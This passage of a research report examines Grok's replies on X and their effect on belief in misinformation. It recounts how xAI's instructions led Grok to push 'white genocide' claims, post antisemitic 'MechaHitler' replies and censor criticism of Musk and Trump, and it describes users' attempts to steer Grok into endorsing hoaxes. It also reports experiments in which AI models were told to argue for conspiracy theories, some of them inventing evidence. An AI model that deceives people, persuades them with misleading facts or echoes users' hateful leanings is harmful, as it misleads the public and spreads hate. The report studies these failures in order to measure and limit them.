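Something similar had happened in London five weeks earlier. Full Fact's *No, a Met Police video of the 'Unite the Kingdom' rally* (2025) reports that Grok and some social media users said a police video of a rally on 13 September showed an anti-lockdown protest from 2020. In both cases the footage was real and recent, and Grok's answer supported people who suspected its publishers of lying.

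### Changes to Grok's instructions

Early on 14 May 2025, someone at xAI changed Grok's instructions, and Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated threads. A South African court has rejected the theory that there is a campaign to wipe out white South Africans. An Associated Press story in Newsday (2025) describes such replies in exchanges about baseball, video games and the streaming service HBO Max. Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist, posted a photo from a dog show, asked Grok "is this true?" and got an answer about attacks on white farmers.

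xAI said that an employee had made an unauthorised change directing Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. It promised to publish Grok's instructions and to stop employees from changing them without review. The explanation fits what Grok wrote in a thread about a congressional hearing. According to Thompson (2025), in *Elon Musk's Grok Chatbot Faces Backlash Over White Genocide Claims*, Grok said it was "instructed to accept white genocide as real".

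Not every reply endorsed the theory. The answer to Golbeck called it "highly controversial" and described what some people argue. But even a balanced reply could have introduced the theory to someone who had opened a thread about a dog show.

The instructions caused a different problem on 8 July, when Grok praised Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler" and repeated antisemitic conspiracy theories. NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) describes a widely viewed thread in which Grok claimed that a woman in a screenshot was celebrating the deaths of white children in recent floods in Texas. Grok tagged an account that apparently had nothing to do with her and wrote "every damn time" about the account's surname, Steinberg. The screenshot seems to have come from a video at least four years old. When users asked Grok what it meant, it repeated the insinuation,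 calling the remark a "cheeky nod" to a meme about Jewish surnames, as CBS News' *Grok, Elon Musk's AI chatbot on X, posts antisemitic comments, later deleted* reports.

xAI blamed a few lines of instructions that had been active for 16 hours. As Gold reports in *xAI issues lengthy apology for violent and antisemitic Grok social media posts*, they told Grok not to be afraid of offending "people who are politically correct", to reflect the tone and context of a post, and to reply like a human and keep the exchange engaging. Willison (2025) quotes a longer explanation, in which xAI said it had run experiments to find the lines responsible. It concluded that they had made Grok reinforce leanings that users had already expressed in a thread, including hate speech.

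In May, Grok brought up one theory in unrelated threads, whereas in July it tended to go along with extreme views that were already there. The May replies probably introduced the theory to more people, while the July replies may have done more to reassure people already inclined to believe what they read.

The failures were short, but Grok posts a lot. At the average rate that Mei and colleagues measured later in 2025, it would post about 209,000 replies in 16 hours, which would get roughly 31 million views. The number of people who saw antisemitic replies in July must have been much smaller, because most replies were about other things.

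An outside count would be difficult now because xAI deleted posts. Migliarini and colleagues collected data covering March to early October 2025, but their software flagged oddly few of Grok's replies as toxic (366, or 0.09%) and none as an attack on a group's identity. The worst replies may have been deleted before the researchers collected the threads, or the software may have missed coded phrases such as "every damn time". The researchers describe their figure as a lower bound.

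xAI had also blamed an employee in February 2025, when Grok's instructions told it to censor criticism of Musk and Donald Trump. That makes three public failures in six months that xAI traced to its own instructions.

### Questions that invite support

Users can also try to steer Grok. Using an AI classifier, Mei and colleagues found that users wanted support for an argument in 18.9% of interactions. One user asked Grok to explain the saying "birds of a feather flock together", then asked why it was relevant to the people in a birthday book made for Jeffrey Epstein, the late sex offender. The second question invited Grok to present guilt by association as its own conclusion. A screenshot of only the answer would not show the questions that led to it.

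Lead Stories' *Prebunk* (2026) describes a cruder attempt, in which in September 2026 an X account that calls itself parody posted fake New York Post headlines with questions for Grok. One headline presented a man smiling in a hospital bed as a Jewish teacher whom Islamic State terrorists had slashed. In the caption, the account claimed that he had faked the attack and asked Grok to answer "yes or no". The photo actually came from a 2016 magazine article about kidney donation. Answering "yes" would have endorsed the hoax claim, and "no" would have implied that the attack was real.

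Under another headline, about a man who changed Australia's rules on abortion, the account asked Grok to start with his religious background. An accurate answer could promote an antisemitic theory as easily as a false answer.

The way a user words an opinion affects how likely language models are to go along with it. *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) tested 14 models on factual questions with known answers. The researchers asked each question alone, with a correct opinion and with an incorrect one, and worded the opinions in 21 ways. The models were most likely to go along with an opinion when the user presented it as shared, as in "we think", and least affected when the user attributed it to another AI.

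The test did not involve public replies, and Mei and colleagues saw little of this behaviour from Grok on X. So there is good evidence that users try to get Grok to support conspiracy theories, but little evidence of how often they succeed.

### Correct replies that might spread a claim

A correct reply usually has to mention the claim it rejects. Repetition can make a statement seem truer, so the reply could in theory raise belief among people who had never seen the claim. This should be rare on X, since Grok's answer normally appears below the post that made the claim. The main exceptions are requests made in an opening post, about 6% of Mei and colleagues' sample, and replies that people quote to their own followers.

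The experiments on corrections are also reassuring. In Tang's study of vaccine misinformation, parents who saw a false claim and a bot's correction were better informed afterwards than parents who saw neither.

The effect on people's feeds is harder to rule out. If X's ranking system treats replies as a sign of interest, each request and each answer could bring a false post to more people. The requests and answers about the fake video of the wrecked airport totaled 665 posts.

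Even a small increase in a post's audience could matter, because so few readers see the reply. Suppose 100,000 people read a false post and 1,000 of them also see a reply that lowers their belief by 3 points. Added together, that is a fall of 3,000 points. Porter and Wood's experiments suggest that seeing a false claim raises belief by no more than 2 points. At that rate, 1,500 extra readers who never opened the replies would cancel the benefit:

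1,500 × 2 = 1,000 × 3

The requests would have to increase the post's audience by only 1.5% to do this. Nobody outside X appears to have tested whether they increase it. People who argue with a post themselves also add activity, perhaps more than the requests do, because Grok's replies draw fewer further replies than human replies do.

### Experiments with AI that promotes conspiracy theories

The best evidence of how a misleading AI can affect belief comes from four experiments on 3,996 Americans, reported in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026). The paper expands *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, from January 2026, by adding newer models and a test of what people would post online.

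Each participant described a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. The researchers kept only people with ratings between 25 and 75, so that belief could rise or fall, then randomly assigned each one to an AI that argued against the theory ("debunking") or for it ("bunking"). An automated fact-check classed 91% of the theories as false and 2% as true.

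The AI started from the participant's own description, and participants sent about four or five messages on average. In every experiment except the third, the researchers allowed the AI to invent evidence. They did not include a control group that discussed an unrelated topic, because earlier studies had found almost no change in such groups.

| Experiment | AI model | Participants | Change in belief after bunking | Change in belief after debunking |
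|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | 1,092 | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| 2 | Standard GPT-4o | 814 | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| 3 | Standard GPT-4o, told to use only accurate arguments | 818 | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| 4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 1,272 across all four models | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| 4 | Gemini 3 Pro | | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| 4 | Grok 4 | | +20.9 | −18.5 |
| 4 | GPT-5.2 | | −14.0 | – |

In the first two experiments, the AI was about as good at raising belief in a conspiracy theory (bunking) as at lowering it (debunking). OpenAI's safeguards made little difference, since the standard GPT-4o tried to promote the theory in 97% of the bunking conversations. But debunking produced more very large changes. In the first experiment, 16% of people moved at least 40 points after debunking, compared with 7% after bunking.

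Participants didn't seem to notice that the bunking AI was misleading them. In the first two experiments, they rated it as more informative and less adversarial than the debunking AI, and about equally unbiased. In a combined analysis of all four experiments, however, participants rated the debunking AI better overall. The paper does not explain this conflict, so it is unclear whether people generally prefer the bunking AI.

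Instructing GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments cut the effect of bunking (arguing for a conspiracy theory) by about two-thirds and left debunking about as effective as before. In roughly 15% of the bunking conversations, GPT-4o did not argue for the theory, often because it set out accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory. When it did argue for the theory, it kept about 64% of the persuasive effect it had without the instruction, although only about 6% of its claims were false. It persuaded people by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out context.

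The newer models varied much more in how they responded to instructions to mislead.

| Model | Bunking conversations in which it argued for the theory | Share of its supporting claims that were false | Change in the share of people who would post in support of the theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 40.7% | +8.8 points |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | 88.6% | +4.1 points |
| Grok 4 | 94% | 82.1% | +8.5 points |
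| GPT-5.2 | 21% | 3.6% | −20.8 points |

GPT-5.2 usually argued against the conspiracy theory even though the researchers had told it to argue for it, so belief fell. Among the other three models, Claude raised belief the most and made the smallest share of false claims. Replies can therefore make a theory more convincing without many false statements, which makes this kind of persuasion hard for fact-checkers to catch.

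### Correcting the AI's claims and sharing the theory

After the bunking conversations, the researchers told participants that the AI might have used false information, and a new AI conversation corrected the first AI's false claims. Belief fell by 19.2 points in the first experiment, ending 5.8 points below where it had started, and by 15.4 points in the second, ending 3.2 points below. This is close to a best case, because everybody who had been misled immediately got a detailed correction. The researchers did not test whether the misleading AI would have had a lasting effect without the correction.

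In the fourth experiment, participants also wrote an imaginary social media post about their theory before and after the conversation and rated how likely they would be to share it. After debunking, the share of people who would post in support of the theory fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the share who would post against it rose by 22.2 points. After bunking by Claude, Gemini or Grok, the increases in supportive posts were small, and none was statistically significant.

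Costello and colleagues estimate that when the models followed their instructions, arguing against conspiracy theories (debunking) affected posting about three times as much as arguing for them (bunking). Across all conversations, debunking had 28 times the effect of bunking, but much of that gap comes from GPT-5.2's refusal to promote the theories. The researchers suggest that people are more careful about what they share than about what they privately believe, because sharing something false can damage their reputation.

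### How far the results apply to mistakes

The experiments apply most directly to cases like the one in May 2025, when someone at xAI told Grok how to answer on a political topic. Grok 4 promoted the theory in 94% of the conversations in which the researchers told it to, so a company's instruction could probably have a similar effect.

Unlike the AI in the experiments, an assistant that gives an ordinary wrong reply has not been told to mislead. PolitiFact reports that Grok's public replies are often under 450 characters, which is about 75 words, whereas the AI in the experiments wrote between 820 and 2,580 words on average and responded to the reader's own reasons. The 12 to 23 point increases are therefore too high an estimate for a bystander who reads one reply.

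But readers respond to what a reply says, whatever the reason it is wrong. The participants were also unsure about their theories, like someone who asks "is this true?". If an accurate reply with a specific fact lowers belief by 4 to 8 points in a survey, a wrong reply that sounds equally specific might raise it by a similar amount.

The result of telling the AI to be accurate is encouraging for well-known theories, such as the claim that the US government carried out the 9/11 attacks, because a model has plenty of evidence against them and often rejects them after setting it out. The instruction would help less with new footage. Grok could have been told to be accurate about the Boston crowd and still got the date wrong, because the draft note was part of the evidence it found.

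The success of the corrections is less encouraging for X because people who saw the wrong date in October 2025 had little reason to return to the thread two days later, when Grok was giving the right one. The sharing results suggest that most people misled by a reply would not pass the theory on, but the Boston case shows that a few accounts with large followings can be enough to spread it.

### Replies that contradict conspiracy theories

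Grok often argues against conspiracy theories. Mei and colleagues saw users attack Grok for this, and some accused X of censoring Grok because it would not entertain certain views, many of them related to antisemitism. Other users tested Grok and praised its correct answers. These observations come from samples of exchanges, so they don't show what share of replies contradict a theory, but users would not complain so much if Grok usually agreed with them.

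*Just Asking Questions* (2025), an audit of how several chatbots answered questions about conspiracy theories, found that they generally described each theory and called it a conspiracy theory. Some chatbots often avoided answering, especially about politics. Grok-2 Mini, a much older model than the one on X today, countered the theories with facts and pointed to reliable sources, but it also treated both sides as worth considering. In an answer about 9/11, it referred to the evidence against the "inside job" theory and then suggested ways to explore the theory further, which a reader could take to mean that the question was still open.

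### The same mistake in many threads

A single model that answers everybody can repeat the same mistake in every thread, which statisticians call correlated error. When people correct one another, they make different mistakes, and some of these cancel out.

Suppose nine people each check a claim separately and are right 80% of the time, while nine users ask an AI that is right 90% of the time but always gives the same answer to the same question.

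| Who answers | Chance that any one answer is right | Chance that most of the nine answers are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nine people who judge separately | 80% | 2% |
| One AI that gives nine identical answers | 90% | 10% |

The AI makes half as many mistakes, so a bystander who reads only one answer is better off with it. But someone who reads all nine answers and believes the majority is five times as likely to be misled by the AI. When the AI is wrong, none of its other answers contradicts the mistake, so their agreement looks like confirmation.

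The difference is smaller in practice, because neither assumption quite holds. People copy one another, as they did with the screenshots of the Boston note. Grok's replies are also inconsistent. Some labelled the fake airport video real, and others labelled it fake. In March 2026, its reply to one user placed video of a Glasgow fire in Tel Aviv, and its reply to another labelled a real photo of the same fire AI-generated, according to Full Fact's *Grok wrongly claims footage of Glasgow fire shows blaze in Tel Aviv* (2026). Such inconsistency confuses individual readers but gives careful bystanders a reason to doubt the replies.

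Asking a second AI helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. In Full Fact's trial of five models, several often made the same mistake. The models may share training material or find the same false report when they search.

Mistakes are also easier to fix when the same error appears across many replies. Once Grok had the right date for the Boston footage, it could give that date to everyone who asked, and xAI could change Grok's behaviour in every thread by removing a few lines of instructions. But these fixes change only new answers. Old answers stay in their threads unless somebody deletes them, and screenshots of them can keep circulating.

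## How to measure the effect on a live platform

Nobody appears to have measured how Grok's replies affect the beliefs of people who see them on X. Surveys measure how readers respond to replies that researchers show them, and collections of posts record how many views the replies get. To measure the effect on the platform, researchers would have to compare what people believe now with what they would have believed if the same threads had contained no AI replies. They can't observe both, so they need a group of people or threads that approximates X without the replies.

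### The quantity to measure

The quantity is the change in belief accuracy, added up over everyone exposed to the replies, compared with the same threads without them. It can be written as:

total change = views × (share right × gain per view − share wrong × loss per view) × share that lasts

The gain per view is the average rise in a viewer's belief accuracy after a correct reply, in belief points. The loss per view is the average fall after an incorrect reply. Both averages include people who had the reply on their screen but didn't read it. The share that lasts is the fraction of the change that remains at a later date, such as a month afterwards.

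Suppose, for illustration, that replies get 1 million views, of which 80% are of correct replies, 10% are of wrong replies, and 10% are of hedged replies that have no effect. One viewer in four reads the reply, and reading a correct or wrong one moves belief by 4 points, so the average gain or loss per view is 1 point. A fifth of the change lasts a month.

1,000,000 × (0.8 × 1 − 0.1 × 1) × 0.2 = 140,000 belief points

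If 500,000 people account for those views, each person's beliefs become 0.28 points more accurate on average. If wrong replies moved people twice as far as right ones, the total gain in accuracy would fall to 120,000 points. The replies would do net harm only if a wrong one moved people more than eight times as far as a right one.

The shares have to be shares of views, because a few replies get most of the views and may be less accurate than the rest. Suppose 900 replies get 20 views each and 90% of them are right, while 100 replies under viral posts get 1,290 views each and 70% of them are right. Then 88% of the replies are right, but only 72% of the views are of right replies. If each view of a right reply gains 1 point, each view of a wrong reply loses 1 point, and no replies are hedged, the net gain is 0.45 points per view, whereas using the share of replies would give 0.76.

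Researchers could fill in the formula with estimates from separate studies, but they would have to assume that each estimate holds on X. For example, *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) applies the result of a YouTube experiment, which tested short videos warning people about manipulation techniques, to a model of Twitter. The strongest effect in the experiment was about the size of a rise from 50% to 56.5%. The researchers had to assume that the effect would be the same on Twitter, that it would last the full month they modelled, that people who were less easily misled would share proportionally less misinformation, and that the videos wouldn't change how much people viewed.

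The formula also leaves out side effects. Requests might bring a false post to more people, corrections might make readers doubt true claims, and some contributors might stop writing Community Notes. An experiment on the platform could measure some of these effects, but an estimate based on surveys would miss them.

### Why simple comparisons mislead

The easiest method is to compare posts that Grok has answered with posts it hasn't, but a difference in belief between the two groups may not be due to Grok. People ask Grok about posts that already look doubtful, and about viral posts, which attract other corrections. If readers rate the claims in the first group at 40 belief points and those in the second at 60, these factors could explain the entire 20-point gap.

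Comparing the same post before and after Grok's answer has a similar problem. Wack and Warren looked at the 4,565 queried posts on which contributors had written a Community Note, whether or not it was displayed. The first note came before the first request to Grok in 45.5% of cases, and the median note came half an hour after that request. People were therefore starting to challenge these posts in several ways at about the same time, so a later fall in reposts could be due to any of them.

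Posts with unanswered requests to Grok have an advantage as a comparison group because somebody doubted those posts too, but outsiders can't reliably identify them. Wack and Warren had no usable reply for 11,846 of their 47,899 requests. Their records marked 4,657 of these as having no reply, nobody had tried to collect a reply for 3,655, and 3,533 were ambiguous. X also gives replies only to paying users when demand is high, so unanswered requests may come mostly from people who don't pay, during busy news periods.

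Asking people who use Grok whether it changed their minds would miss most of the people its replies could affect, who are bystanders. The people who ask Grok questions are also self-selected and lean Republican.

Likes, reposts and replies are easy to count but don't measure belief. Chuai and colleagues found that authors whose posts received a Community Note got fewer replies to their new posts in the following week. Readers may have trusted these authors less, but X may also have shown the new posts to fewer people, or the authors may have written about less interesting subjects. Wack and Warren point out that they couldn't see whether users accepted Grok's answers or changed their beliefs, and the same is true of every dataset of public posts.

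### Survey experiments

In a survey experiment, such as the one by Renault and colleagues, researchers randomly decide who sees a reply and then ask everyone what they believe. Because the groups otherwise differ only by chance, a difference in average belief larger than chance would produce must come from the reply.

This design is good for estimating how far a right or wrong reply moves someone who reads it, but it can't show how many people would have read the reply on X. Researchers could partly address this by building a realistic thread, placing the reply where X would put it, and letting participants scroll past. They could also ask half of the participants to rate the claims again a month later, to measure what share of the effect lasts.

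The survey has to include both true and false claims, or researchers can't tell better judgement from general suspicion. It also needs replies that are wrong, preferably ones Grok posted, because the loss per view is the least studied part of the formula. Researchers would then have to correct the errors for everyone who saw them, as Costello and colleagues did after their AI argued for conspiracy theories.

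### Hiding replies from some users

A platform could hide its assistant's replies from a random sample of users and later ask both groups about the claims in threads they had opened. Twitter ran a similar experiment when it first tested Community Notes, although it measured likes and retweets rather than belief. This design accounts for things a survey can't, such as where the reply appears in the thread and whether people scroll past it.

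The closest example seems to be a Facebook experiment in *The Influence of the Vocal Few* (2026). Its second campaign reached about 1 million people in 18 clusters of ZIP codes with different politics. Within each cluster, the researchers used Meta's testing tools to randomly assign people to see no comments under a post, supportive comments, opposing comments, or one of each. Real users had written the comments, and participants didn't know they were in an experiment. The comments had their largest effect in conservative areas, where people already engaged least with the posts. The field experiment couldn't measure people's beliefs, so the researchers ran a parallel survey with the same posts and comments.

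Users who can't see Grok's replies would still see "@grok is this true?", so they would know that somebody doubted the post. They might also see other people quoting the answer. An experiment with three groups would separate the effect of the question from the effect of the answer. One group would see the thread as it is, another would see the question without the answer, and the last would see neither.

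The platform could estimate the gain from correct replies and the loss from wrong ones without deliberately publishing anything false. It would record which replies each person saw or would have seen, and independent fact-checkers would rate the claims once the facts were established. Grok's verdicts couldn't be used to judge which replies were correct, because the experiment partly measures what happens when those verdicts are wrong.

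People who already avoid the replies, for example by muting Meta AI on Threads, can't replace a randomly assigned control group, because they probably trust AI less than others and may follow the news differently.

### Interference and whole threads

Hiding replies from individual users has another weakness, interference, in which one person's treatment affects another person's outcome. If a user reads Grok's answer and repeats it in the thread, users from whom X hid the answer can still learn it. Suppose a reply raises belief accuracy by 4 points among users who see it and, through them, by 1 point among users who don't. The experiment would find only a 3-point difference, understating the reply's effect.

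A platform can reduce this problem by randomising threads. In half of the threads, the assistant would answer in public as usual, and in the other half it would answer the requester privately. Everyone in a thread would then see the same thing. But a rumour often appears in many threads, so a reader could see it with an answer in one and without an answer in another. Randomising whole claims, so that every thread about a rumour gets the same treatment, would prevent most of this.

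Grouping people or threads increases the sample an experiment needs, because readers of the same thread tend to resemble each other and each extra reader adds less information. Statisticians multiply the required sample by 1 + (m − 1) × r, where m is the number of people surveyed per thread and r is how alike their answers are, from 0 to 1. With 50 people per thread and r = 0.02, the multiplier is 1.98, so the experiment needs almost twice as many people.

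Smaller groups let more effects leak between them, but larger groups leave fewer units to randomise. *Causal clustering* (Viviano, Lei and colleagues, 2023) shows how to choose groups that minimise the worst likely error, and gives simple conditions for when randomising individuals is better than randomising groups. It illustrates the method with data on Facebook's whole network.

Leaks can also be worth measuring, since they are part of the effect. *Celebrity messages reduce online hate and limit its spread* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers showed video ads with Nigerian celebrities to some users and then looked for effects on people connected to them. Users counted as having high exposure if at least 70% of their earlier mentions of other participants were of people who got the ads, and low exposure if at least 70% were of people who didn't. The analysis left out users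 in between and divided the rest into four groups, by high or low exposure and by whether they got the ads themselves.

Well-connected users are more likely to end up in some of these groups than in others. The researchers therefore simulated the random assignment many times to estimate each user's chance of landing in each group, and gave more weight to users who had landed in a group that was unlikely for them. A platform could use the same method for AI replies. Among users who see no AI replies, it could compare those whose contacts mostly see them with those whose contacts mostly don't.

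### Rollouts, outages and national blocks

Sometimes a company's decision or an accident creates a comparison that researchers can use. Meta's Threads test covers only five countries, so researchers could survey people there and in similar countries before and after it began. Suppose belief accuracy rises from 60 to 63 in Malaysia, one of the five, and from 60 to 61 in a comparison country over the same months. The estimated effect is the difference between the two changes, or 2 points. This method, difference-in-differences, removes the influence of anything that affects both countries equally.

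The comparison fails when something else affects only one group. Mexico, one of the test countries, co-hosted the football World Cup a few weeks after the test began, which probably changed which rumours its users saw. Researchers can check whether the groups were already drifting apart before the change, as Chuai and colleagues did week by week in their study of corrected authors. But the test covers only five countries, which Meta did not choose at random, so one unusual country could still drive the result. The comparison also became less clean in July 2026, when people in the other countries got a private chat with Meta AI. Researchers who hadn't surveyed these countries before May have no baseline.

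An outage allows a sharper comparison over a shorter time. If Grok stopped answering for six hours, researchers could compare posts from those hours with posts from just before and after. Nobody chooses which posts go unanswered, although outages may be more common when heavy news traffic overloads the system. The bigger difficulty is that researchers would have to survey readers almost immediately, before the effect of the answers on the other posts faded, and most would find out about the outage too late.

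A national block of an assistant could last for weeks, leaving time for surveys. But governments are most likely to block an assistant after a scandal, which may itself change what people believe about AI and the claims involved. Some users would also get around the block. If a government blocked the whole platform, the queried posts would disappear along with the replies, so the comparison could not isolate the effect of the replies.

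### Browser extensions

Outside researchers can alter what volunteers see on X without the company's help. *Reranking Social Media Feeds* (2024) is a practical guide to doing this with a browser extension, a small program that the volunteer installs. When the volunteer opens X, the extension intercepts the posts that X's server sends, passes them to the researchers' server for scoring, and displays the changed feed. The experiment in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024) used such an extension to move hostile political posts up or down people's X feeds.

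A browser extension would hide Grok's replies from half of the volunteers. It could also record each time a reply appeared or would have appeared, then ask volunteers a short question about the claim a day later. This is about as close as an outside researcher can get to the platform experiment described above.

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker et al., 2026) used a browser extension to test several new ways of ranking posts on Facebook, X and Reddit. The extension could add content as well as reorder it. Because it ran in Chrome, the researchers recruited people who did at least 30% of their social media use on a desktop computer. From July to September 2024, 17,095 people installed it, but only 9,386 (55%) kept it for a week. Those who stay may be unusual, and the comparison becomes biased if one version of the feed makes more people leave than another. The volunteers also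 know that researchers are watching, and the extension misses everything they read on their phones.

### A precedent with bots on Twitter

*Incentivizing News Consumption on Social Media Platforms Using Large Language Models* (Askari, Chhabra and colleagues, 2024) describes a large field experiment, run between 19 January and 3 February 2023, in which AI-written replies appeared under people's tweets. The researchers wanted to know whether the replies would get people to engage more with news. The replies didn't check facts, but an experiment with replies that did would face much the same practical problems.

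The experiment began with 118,032 US accounts that had used at least one of 1,763 keywords about sports, entertainment or lifestyle during a week in September 2022. The researchers removed accounts that had tweeted only once or more than 20 times, accounts with unusually few or many followers, and likely bots. They randomly assigned the remaining 28,457 users to three groups. One group would get replies from bots with female names and photos, another from bots with male names and photos, and a control group would get none.

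Every eight hours, a program checked the users' timelines. When someone in the first two groups had used a keyword, one of 28 bots replied to them, at most once a day. GPT-2, an early language model, wrote a comment relevant to the tweet, such as praise for a baseball pitcher. The program then added a link to the relevant section of a reliable and politically balanced news site and encouraged the user to follow the outlet. The bots sent 28,211 replies in two weeks.

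Askari and colleagues compared users' activity before the experiment and in the week after it. Users who had received at least one reply followed about 0.7 more news accounts than the control group, and those who had received replies from a female bot liked slightly more news content (0.04 standard deviations). The replies had no significant effect on sharing news or on sharing or liking political posts. The gains were mostly among people who had already been tweeting about politics.

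With about 9,500 people in each group, the experiment could reliably detect effects as small as about d = 0.04. The effect on liking news was about that size, and the experiment would probably have failed to detect smaller changes in the other outcomes.

During the two weeks, 36% of the sample had no chance of getting a reply, because 6,477 users didn't tweet and another 3,674 tweeted without using a keyword. Askari and colleagues therefore ran two analyses. One compared everybody in the groups as assigned, which keeps the benefit of random assignment but dilutes the effect. The other compared only the users who got replies with the control group, after weighting those users to match the control group's numbers of followers, tweets and likes, but they could still have differed from the control group in other ways. Comparing only the users in each group who had used a keyword might have been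 better, and was possible because the program also recorded the control group's tweets.

Incomplete data added to the uncertainty. Twitter's developer interface returned partial lists of followed accounts, and Askari and colleagues had full before-and-after lists for only 11,254 users. They also didn't measure beliefs, and say they can't tell whether the replies affected anybody's political attitudes. Users sent only 241 responses to the bots, fewer than one for every hundred of the bots' replies, so a bot that asked people what they believed would probably have received very few answers.

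The experiment also raises ethical questions. The researchers picked the participants from public tweets, so these people hadn't volunteered. Each bot's profile said it shared quality news and was run by researchers at the University of California, Davis, but didn't mention that the account was automated. The bots also had realistic photos and human names. The limit of one reply a day was partly meant to avoid irritating people.

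Posting replies about contested claims would be riskier than posting links to sports pages, because a wrong reply could mislead people who never agreed to take part. Hiding existing replies from a random group is easier to defend, because it adds nothing false to the platform and nobody yet knows whether the people who see the replies are better off.

### How many people an experiment needs

The smaller the effect, the more people it takes to tell it apart from chance. The usual formula for the number of people in each of two groups is:

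n per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the experiment an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of size d. Because d is squared, detecting an effect one-fifth as large takes 25 times as many people.

| Situation | Average effect (d) | People per group |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone reads a reply that has d = 0.2 | 0.2 | 392 |
| Everyone reads a weaker reply | 0.1 | 1,568 |
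| A very small average effect | 0.02 | 39,200 |
| 1 in 20 users sees a reply that has d = 0.2 | 0.01 | 156,800 |

The last row is the most realistic for a platform that simply hides replies from some of its users. Only the people who would have seen a reply can be affected, so the average effect is 0.2 / 20 = 0.01. The sample sizes in the table include only people who answer the survey, so if 2% of those invited respond, the platform has to invite 7.84 million users per group.

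The same experiment needs to survey only 392 people per group, 1/400 as many, if the platform limits the survey to people who opened a thread at the point where a reply appeared, or would have appeared, because everyone in the comparison could then have been affected. About 7,840 users per group would have to be browsing to yield that many respondents. Dividing the measured effect by 20 gives the average effect across all users.

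Asking people about their beliefs beforehand also reduces the sample needed, because their earlier answers explain much of the variation in their later ones. If the correlation between the two is 0.7, the required sample falls by about half, from 156,800 to roughly 80,000. But asking about a rumour may make people pay more attention when they see it on X.

The extension used by Stray and colleagues kept 9,386 people for at least a week. If they were split into two equal groups, the smallest effect they could detect would be about 0.06, six times the diluted effect. But an extension can record who would have seen a reply, so the comparison could be limited to those people, who would be 1 in 20 of the sample, or about 235 per group. That is still fewer than the 392 needed per group, unless the experiment ran long enough for more people to come across a reply. The extension could also move the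 replies to the top of the thread so that more people saw them, but the experiment would then be testing a different product from the one on X.

### What outsiders can get

Anyone can buy access to public posts through X's developer interface, the API. *X replaces its $200 entry-level API plan with a pay-per-use model* (Duong, 2026) describes the change from fixed plans at $200 and $5,000 to pay-per-use pricing. Customers buy credits in advance and are limited to 3 million post reads a month unless they have an Enterprise plan. Each read costs $0.005, according to Czuryszkiewicz (2026), so reaching the monthly limit costs $15,000.

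The monthly cap is high enough for many studies of the replies. Bobek and colleagues collected Grok's replies by searching X separately for each minute of nearly three months, then retrieved the question and the queried post behind each reply. Their final dataset of 407,431 posts would cost about $2,000 at the current price. But Grok averaged about 13,000 replies an hour in late 2025, which is more than 9 million posts a month, three times the cap.

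Repeating the Twitter bot experiment would be harder. Askari and colleagues collected about 10.3 million records of tweets and likes before and after it. Collecting that many from X would cost about $51,000 if X charges for each record as a post read. The researchers had warned that changes to the API after Elon Musk bought Twitter might make such experiments impossible.

Researchers can also use ads to reach chosen users. In *Follow Nudges without Budges*, Kurek, Budak and colleagues (2025) showed ads on X to 28,582 people who followed accounts that spread health misinformation, encouraging them to follow reliable health sources. One of the four ads got significantly more clicks than the others, but the researchers judged the method not worth the money because so few people clicked and ads on X were so expensive. An ad could invite people to a survey about a rumour, but the few who clicked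 would be an unusual group.

Community Notes data are free. The release that Wack and Warren downloaded on 1 October 2026 held 3.1 million notes, 235 million ratings and a history of each note's status. X also publishes the scoring code. Researchers can use these to work out when a note appeared on a queried post and exclude such posts from a study of AI replies, so that they don't attribute a note's effect to Grok. The data don't show who saw the notes.

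Indicator's tracker of the most queried posts is free to its subscribers. For each post, it lists the number of requests, a typical answer from Grok, and any Community Notes attached or proposed. A survey team could use it to find a spreading claim and start interviewing the same day, though the most queried posts may differ from the rest.

### Access under the EU's Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act offers the best hope of getting the platforms' internal data. Eligible researchers can ask very large platforms directly for public data, but for non-public data a national regulator must first vet them and approve the request. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025) lists examples of the non-public data they may request, including individual users' histories of the content they saw and the results of A/B tests, in which a platform shows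 different versions of a feature to random groups. A viewing history would show who had Grok's reply on their screen, which no public source does.

So far, this is only a possibility. The European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026) reports 49 applications by 19 May, some of them about AI features. Regulators had still approved none by mid-September, according to a talk by Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS, reported in Bruns's *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act* (2026). Weller said applicants must belong to a research organisation, study a systemic risk to the EU, have no commercial interests, meet data security standards, and show that they can't get the data elsewhere, but they needn't live in the EU.

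Researchers also can't use the law to make a platform run an experiment. A platform can ask a regulator to amend a request because the data don't exist, so researchers could request the results of a test that hid Grok's replies only if X had already run one. Results from the Threads test would be even harder to request, because research under this law has to concern risks in the EU and none of the test's five countries is a member.

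Access to public data on X should improve sooner. The European Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025, including €40 million for failures on data access. In July 2026 it accepted X's plan to give eligible researchers public data free of charge, process their applications faster, and drop the contract terms that forbid them to collect public posts automatically (European Commission, *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act*, 2026). X has until about mid-January 2027 to make these changes. The board of national regulators that advises the Commission thought the plan insufficient.

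In *What X's Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access*, Bekavac and Palmieri (2026) warn that approved researchers may still get incomplete data. They compared the posts that Instagram and TikTok showed to test accounts during two elections with the data that the platforms' research tools returned. Instagram's tool left out 49% of the posts because the accounts behind them had too few followers. Within weeks, about a fifth of the TikTok posts had become unavailable, and roughly twice that share of the political ones. TikTok's tool also supplied only 32 of the 186 pieces of information that a user's browser receives about a post, and the missing ones included moderation and AI labels.

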